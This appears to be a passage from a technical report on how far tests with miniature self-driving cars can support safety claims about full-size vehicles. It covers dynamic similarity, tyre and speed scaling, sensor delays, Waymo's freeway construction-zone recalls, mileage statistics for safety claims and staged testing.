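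One response is to measure how wrong the sensors or the perception network can be. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) calculates statistical limits on the perception error for different states and uses them in verification. The resulting guarantee holds with a stated probability, but only if later conditions resemble those in which the errors were measured. The paper tests this on a simulated car climbing a hill. The F1TENTH example in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) is also simulated, so neither paper tests its method against the reflections that caused the crashes in the hallway.

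### Stopping on an empty track and in traffic

An alarm prevents a failure only if the car then does something safe. On an empty miniature track, the car can stop, because nothing is behind it and a false alarm delays it by only a few seconds.

Stopping takes much more room at road speeds. With a delay of t seconds and a deceleration of a, a car travelling at speed v needs

d = v t + v² / (2a)

With Yuhas and colleagues' delay of 0.54 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², a robot travelling at 0.3 m/s stops in 17 centimetres, while a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 27 metres.

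A sudden stop can also cause a collision. If another car follows one second behind and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, it will hit the first car even if both brake equally hard. A car that has stopped in a junction or a fast lane remains a hazard. Slowing down gradually or pulling over may be safer, but both require the car to perceive its lane and the surrounding traffic, often with the same camera whose images triggered the alarm.

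## What a miniature can show about safety on public roads

A test on a miniature supports a conclusion about a full-size car only if the two cars respond alike to their commands and face comparable hazards. Engineers can calculate much of the effect of size on a car's response, but the hazards a miniature faces depend on what the testers thought to put on the track.

### Dynamic similarity

Aircraft and ship designers have long tested scale models. They compare a model with the original using dimensionless groups, which are combinations of physical quantities whose units cancel. One example is the distance from a car's front axle to its centre of gravity, divided by its wheelbase. According to the Buckingham Pi theorem, an equation in n physical quantities with r basic dimensions, such as mass, length and time, is equivalent to an equation in n − r such groups. If every group has the same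 value for a model car and a full-size car, the two are dynamically similar, and the motion of one predicts the motion of the other after a change of units.

Brennan and Alleyne (1999), in *A Scaled Testbed for Vehicle Control*, applied the theorem to model cars on a treadmill, using a version of the bicycle model that includes tyre slip. In the table, m is the car's mass, U its speed and L its wheelbase. The centre of gravity lies a distance a behind the front axle and b ahead of the rear one. I is the car's resistance to turning about a vertical axis. C is the cornering stiffness, the sideways force that the front or rear tyres produce per unit of slip angle. The full-size values are averages for four mid-size vehicles.

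| Group | Model car at about 3 m/s | Full-size car at 23.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| a/L | 0.423 | 0.420 |
| b/L | 0.577 | 0.580 |
| C_front L/(mU²) | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| C_rear L/(mU²) | 0.270 | 0.262 |
| I/(mL²) | 0.276 | 0.259 |

With these values, the model predicts that a sideways disturbance dies out at a rate of 4.8 per second in the model car and 4.6 per second in the full-size one. To get this agreement, Brennan and Alleyne attached weights to the front and rear of the model car to correct its inertia. Changing the speed can also make the tyre groups match. Their result shows that a model car can match a full-size one, but an unmodified hobby car may behave very differently.

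The match also covers only gentle driving on a flat road. According to Brennan (2004), in *Similarity Conditions for Comparing Closed Loop Vehicle Roll and Pitch Dynamics*, the bicycle model is a good approximation for full-size cars up to accelerations of about 0.3 g (three tenths of gravitational acceleration). Accounting for how a car leans in bends and dives under braking adds more groups, including the height of the centre of gravity and the width between the wheels, each divided by the wheelbase. *Development of a Scaled Setup for Experimental Study* (2025) lists 13 groups for a study of how cornering affects an electric vehicle's energy use. The researchers modified their model car to match a Rivian R1T pick-up truck closely.

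A controller tuned on one car should work on a similar car once its inputs, outputs and time step have been converted. Kir Hromatko, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Direct transfer of optimized controllers to similar systems using dimensionless MPC*, designed such a controller and tried it on a simulated pendulum and a simulated racing car. In both tests, the controller used the same model as the simulator, so the tests left out any effects missing from that model. The researchers acknowledge that such effects make exact similarity hard to achieve. They suggest calculating how strongly each dimensionless group affects the controller, since a mismatch in some groups may hardly matter.

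### Two ways to convert a speed

Stocco and colleagues' 1:16 Donkey Car drove at up to 1.4 metres per second. Multiplying by 16 gives 22.4 metres per second, or about 80 km/h. At that speed, a full-size car covers as many of its own lengths per second as the model does. Brennan's analysis contains another group, gL/U², which compares gravity with inertia. To keep this group the same, speed must grow with the square root of length:

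1.4 m/s × √16 = 5.6 m/s, or about 20 km/h

The choice matters in curves. In a curve with a radius of one metre, the Donkey Car's sideways acceleration is 1.4²/1 = 1.96 m/s², or 0.2 g. The corresponding full-size curve has a radius of 16 metres. A car taking it at 80 km/h would need 3.2 g, far more than ordinary tyres can provide. With a friction coefficient of 1, it would start to slide at about 45 km/h. At 20 km/h, it would need the same 0.2 g as the model.

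Brennan and Alleyne's cars matched at similar numbers of lengths per second, which seems to contradict this. The explanation is in their tyre group, which is the product of two others:

CL/(mU²) = C/(mg) × gL/U²

When a 1:16 car covers as many of its own lengths per second as the full-size car, its gL/U² is 16 times as large. The tyre group can still match if the model's tyre stiffness, relative to its weight, is a sixteenth of the original's. The model then steers like the full-size car in gentle manoeuvres, but its sideways acceleration is still only a sixteenth as large, so it keeps its grip in bends where the original would skid.

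Measuring speed in car lengths per second is reasonable for judging whether a policy receives enough images to follow the lane markings. For skidding, braking distance or rollover, the lower speed is the relevant one. A claim that a model car was tested "at the equivalent of 80 km/h" is therefore incomplete unless the testers say which quantity they kept constant.

### Tyres, sensors, delays and crash energy

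Small tyres can behave like large ones, but only if they are chosen carefully. In *Dimensionless Analysis of Tire Characteristics for Vehicle Dynamics Studies* (2004), Alleyne and Polley pressed air-filled model-aeroplane tyres, 11 to 15 centimetres in diameter, onto a treadmill at different angles and loads. The sideways force rose and levelled off along a curve with nearly the same shape as that of full-size tyres. However, the small tyres had proportionately taller sidewalls, which flexed more and gave less sideways force at a given angle. The distributions for small and full-size tyres agreed only after Alleyne and Polley multiplied each tyre's stiffness by a measure of its sidewall height. The results apply to air-filled tyres, and solid or foam ones would need separate tests.

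A full-size car's tyres also behave differently from day to day. Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, list temperature, air pressure and vehicle load among the influences on tyre behaviour, and consider it infeasible to model all of them accurately. They regard small racing robots as useful for checking algorithms but say the results do not transfer directly to full-size vehicles.

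Sensor errors do not scale down with the car. A range sensor error of 2 centimetres on a 1:16 track is equivalent to 32 centimetres on a road. A camera's noise depends on the light and the sensor chip, and its exposure time does not depend on the size of the car.

Delays can make a miniature harder to drive than a full-size car. Brennan showed that the frequencies of the steering motor and the controller must have the same ratio to U/L, the number of car lengths traveled per second, on both cars. If both cars travel the same number of lengths per second, a 60-millisecond delay on the model represents 60 milliseconds on the road. But if gravity is kept in proportion, events happen four times faster on the 1:16 car, and the same delay represents 240 milliseconds. A policy that weaves on the miniature might then drive steadily in a full-size car with the same computer. The choice of steering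 motor also matters, since one motor on Brennan and Alleyne's cars could follow about one steering cycle per second and another about eight.

Miniature cars crash with so much less energy than full-size cars that their crashes give almost no information about injuries. A 1.5-kilogram car moving at 1.4 metres per second has about 1.5 joules of kinetic energy. A 1,500-kilogram car has about 23,000 joules at 20 km/h and 370,000 at 80 km/h. In miniature tests, a brush with a wall and a head-on collision may each count as one failure, although on a road the first might scratch the paint and the second might kill someone.

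### Methods tried at both sizes

The best evidence on transfer between sizes would come from running the same program on a miniature and a full-size car in matching scenarios. The nearest substitutes are separate studies of the same method. HG-DAgger, in which the demonstrator takes over from the learner at times, did better than behavioural cloning on both Kelly and colleagues' full-size car and Sun and colleagues' 1:10 car. This agreement is encouraging because the tasks, sensors and demonstrators all differed, but those differences also make it impossible to tell how large the advantage would be after a change of scale. Researchers have also used autoencoders with reinforcement learning to train both a full-size car and a Donkey Car to follow a road.

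Froemming-Aldanondo, Rastoskueva and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Low-Resource Lane Following Algorithms for Compute-Constrained Automated Vehicles*, tested five lane-following methods in simple robot simulators and then in small, full-scale electric cars. The cars drove on a university car park course with potholes, faded markings, tree shadows and puddles. Each method had to complete five consecutive laps in each of two lanes. A method that groups nearby line segments into lane markings succeeded on the first attempt in both lanes. A deep network for finding lines mistook cracks and potholes for lines until the researchers filtered its input, and it needed five attempts in the inner lane.

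All the published measurements come from the full-size cars, so the study does not show whether the simulators would have predicted this ranking. Commands for forward speed and turning rate, which suit simple robots, worked when the car drove slowly but made the ride uncomfortable at higher speeds, so the researchers had to command the steering and pedals directly. Their final tests ran at only 1.5 and 2 metres per second on an empty course, so the conditions were in some respects closer to those on a miniature track than on a motorway.

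Steinecker and colleagues made their method less dependent on vehicle size by separating planning from vehicle control. They trained a policy on a simple simulated car and used the policy to predict a path four seconds ahead. A conventional controller then kept a full-size car on that path, at up to 40 km/h on a closed course, with no further training of the policy. A miniature could test the planner in such a system without matching the full-size car's tyres, but the controller would still need tests on the full-size car.

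### Hazards missing from the track

None of the small-scale testbeds that Mokhtarian and colleagues examined has the mix of human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists found in real traffic. Several let a person steer one of the cars, but with limited realism. Someone driving with a joystick risks nothing in a collision, so these experiments are poor evidence of how people behave when a real car cuts in front of them. Mokhtarian and colleagues also list worn or snow-covered markings, slopes, standing water, heavy loads, breakdowns and police stops among the conditions that small-scale tests leave out or rarely include.

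Roadworks on American freeways show how much trouble a single missing hazard can cause. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that one of the company's engineering directors had said beforehand that construction and police activity can differ on freeways. The following April, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones near Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. On May 18, seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026).

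Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled 3,871 cars over a fault in how they handled freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company took corrective action, but on November 5 three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on November 11. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then suspended commercial freeway rides in every market but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo said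 the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

A miniature could have reproduced part of this fault. Someone could place small cones across a lane, put a slow vehicle in the next one, and check whether the planner steers between the cones to avoid the vehicle. If the miniature ran the same planner as the full-size car, this would test the planner's priorities. It would be much weaker evidence about whether the car recognizes a closure, because a real closure combines cones with signs, flashing lights, machinery and workers in arrangements that vary from site to site. The repeat in November suggests that even a company with full-size cars and recordings of the earlier incidents did not cover enough of this variety by correcting the known cases.

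Other recalls involved hazards that a lane-following track would also lack. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns stopped school buses and mentions 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Engineers can build a small version of such a hazard once they know about it, but a clean record on a track without buses doesn't show how a car will behave around them.

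### How many miles a safety claim needs

Fatal crashes are rare enough that even full-size fleets struggle to measure them. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. They asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate was no higher. The calculation is the one for failure-free test drives, applied to miles:

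n = ln(20) / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take much longer. The relative uncertainty of a count of k events is roughly 1.96/√k, so the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

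Couto and colleagues' model car drove at no more than 0.15 metres per second. Running nonstop at that speed, a car would cover about 4,700 kilometres (2,900 miles) a year and take about 94,000 years to reach 275 million miles. Counting each metre as 16, as for a 1:16 scale car, would shorten this to about 5,800 years. A simulator can accumulate miles far faster, but if it repeats the same few roads, the extra miles provide little evidence about other roads.

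The formula also requires deaths or crashes to occur independently, and Waymo's freeway incidents show how this can fail. Seven cars, presumably running much the same software, drove into a closure on one day. Such a fleet can cover a great distance without trouble and then fail several times at one unusual site. Seven such incidents provide less information than seven at unrelated places, and a long clean record beforehand is less reassuring than the formula implies.

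### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet gathers enough data to estimate their rate sooner. In its *Safety Impact* analysis, Waymo compares its crash rates over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
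|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The crash rates for human drivers come from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven. Waymo restricts them to passenger vehicles on the types of road where its service operates and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its own crash counts come from reports that federal rules require. The comparison includes every crash in which a moving Waymo car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault.

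Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. This correction is uncertain, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be 74 per cent. The other two human rates have no such correction.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of an earlier period in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 71 per cent in Los Angeles but 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in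 Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 per cent higher than for people. The study also found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate the same rates for its competitors.

The two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. This evidence does not extend to snow, which is rare in those cities. Waymo's figures also exclude freeways, combine successive versions of the software, and are not adjusted for the time of day. The company does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. This fits Kalra and Paddock's result, since at the national rate human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance.

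Good crash figures are compatible with the freeway ban because the figures describe surface streets and leave out cars that drive through a construction zone without hitting anything. A regulator concerned about construction workers has to count how often cars enter these zones as well as how often they collide with something.

### Staged tests and the approval of vehicles

Testers do not have to wait for rare situations if they can stage them. The expected crash rate is a sum over kinds of situation:

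crashes per mile = Σ fᵢ pᵢ

where fᵢ is how often the car meets situation i per mile and pᵢ is the probability that it then crashes. Suppose a car meets a lane closure once every 10,000 miles and mishandles one in a hundred. That is one failure per million miles, which would take a road fleet a long time to measure. On a track, 299 varied and independent closures without a failure would be enough to put the probability below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At one minute each, the runs would take five hours.

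This does reduce the amount of testing needed, but track tests provide only pᵢ. The frequencies have to come from roads, and the sum leaves out any situation that nobody has listed. Using a miniature also requires assuming that pᵢ is the same for the small car and the large one, and studies of paired tests have found mismatches even between a model car and its own simulated twin.

Waymo uses simulation in a similar way. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo decides whether to release a new version using a safety case, a structured argument that combines a description of the system, the methods for testing it and the test results. The company does not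 treat this study or its crash statistics as sufficient for that decision.

Regulators ask for a similar combination. The United Nations' guidelines for validating automated driving combine simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles lets manufacturers use simulation results, but they must first show that the simulation is credible for its purpose, partly by comparing it with physical tests. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer submitting results from a miniature would have to show how well the miniature represents the full-size vehicle, which would require many of the full-size tests that the miniature was supposed to replace.

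Before California lifts its freeway ban, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A test with a model car and toy cones might help Waymo's engineers find a fault, but it could not show that the sensors on a full-size taxi recognise a closure at freeway speed.

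### Conclusions that survive the change of size

Some conclusions from a miniature require neither exact similarity to full-scale driving nor millions of miles of testing. Each depends on an assumption that a researcher can state and often test.

| Conclusion | What it assumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A failure mechanism exists | it does not depend on a peculiarity of the small car | wrong obstacle positions led a sound planner into obstacles |
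| A general claim is false | the claim includes small cars | formally verified networks still hit walls |
| One method drives better than another | the order is the same at both sizes | takeovers by the demonstrator beat plain cloning |
| A test procedure has a flaw | full-size tests use the same procedure | a robot scored well by spinning on the spot |

Establishing a failure mechanism takes more than recording a crash. Lambertenghi and colleagues, for example, traced their Donkey Car's failures to perception. A full-size car that similarly separates perception from planning could fail in the same way, but how often it does depends on its sensors and surroundings.

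The crashes in Ivanov and colleagues' hallway tests show that a correct proof about a model does not guarantee safe driving with real sensors. They refute only that general guarantee, so a manufacturer's claim about a particular full-size car with better scanners could still be true.

A ranking of methods on model cars may not hold on full-size cars, because the change of size can favour one method. Many model cars have weaker computers, which handicap large networks, and a longer effective delay handicaps policies that react abruptly. Researchers can check for this by repeating the comparison with different delays, cameras and speeds. If the ranking changes in these tests, there is little reason to expect it to hold on a road.

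The most dependable use of a miniature may be to test the test procedure itself. The distance measure that rewarded Duckietown's spinning robot would have the same fault for a car of any size. A laboratory can also use a miniature to check whether its logs record the right times, whether its emergency stop works and whether two operators score the same drive alike. Such errors are cheaper and safer to find with a miniature than with a full-size car.

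### Early filter or misleading guide

Brennan estimated that building a model car and a moderately complex test takes about 100 person-hours and less than 2,000 dollars. The experimenter can deliberately crash the car, spin it or push it off course, then repeat the test. Brennan and Alleyne add that a new controller may be unstable the first time it runs, which is a good reason not to try it in a full-size car. On this view, a miniature is worth its cost if it eliminates enough bad programs, even if it cannot predict the crash rate on public roads.

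The usefulness of a miniature test for screening driving programs depends on how closely success in miniature is related to success at full size. Suppose engineers have 100 candidate programs, of which 20 would drive well in a full-size car. If the miniature test passes 90 per cent of the good programs and 30 per cent of the bad ones, 42 remain, including 18 good ones. The engineers avoid 58 full-size tests and lose two good programs. If the test instead passes half of each group, 50 programs remain, including 10 good ones. The proportion of good programs is still one in five, as it was before the test, and the engineers have lost the other 10 good programs.

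The second case is a realistic danger if the miniature's limitations determine the result. The winning network in the 2019 AI Driving Olympics had to be small enough to run on a single processor, a restriction that would not apply to a car with a powerful computer. Clean markings and steady light can favour a simple program that would lose the lane on a worn road. Repeated competition on the same track makes this worse.

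Engineers can measure how well the miniature works as a filter by occasionally running full-size tests on programs that failed on it. If they test only the programs that passed, they learn how many bad programs the miniature accepts but not how many good ones it rejects. Testing a random sample of ten rejected programs at low speed on a closed course would give a first estimate.
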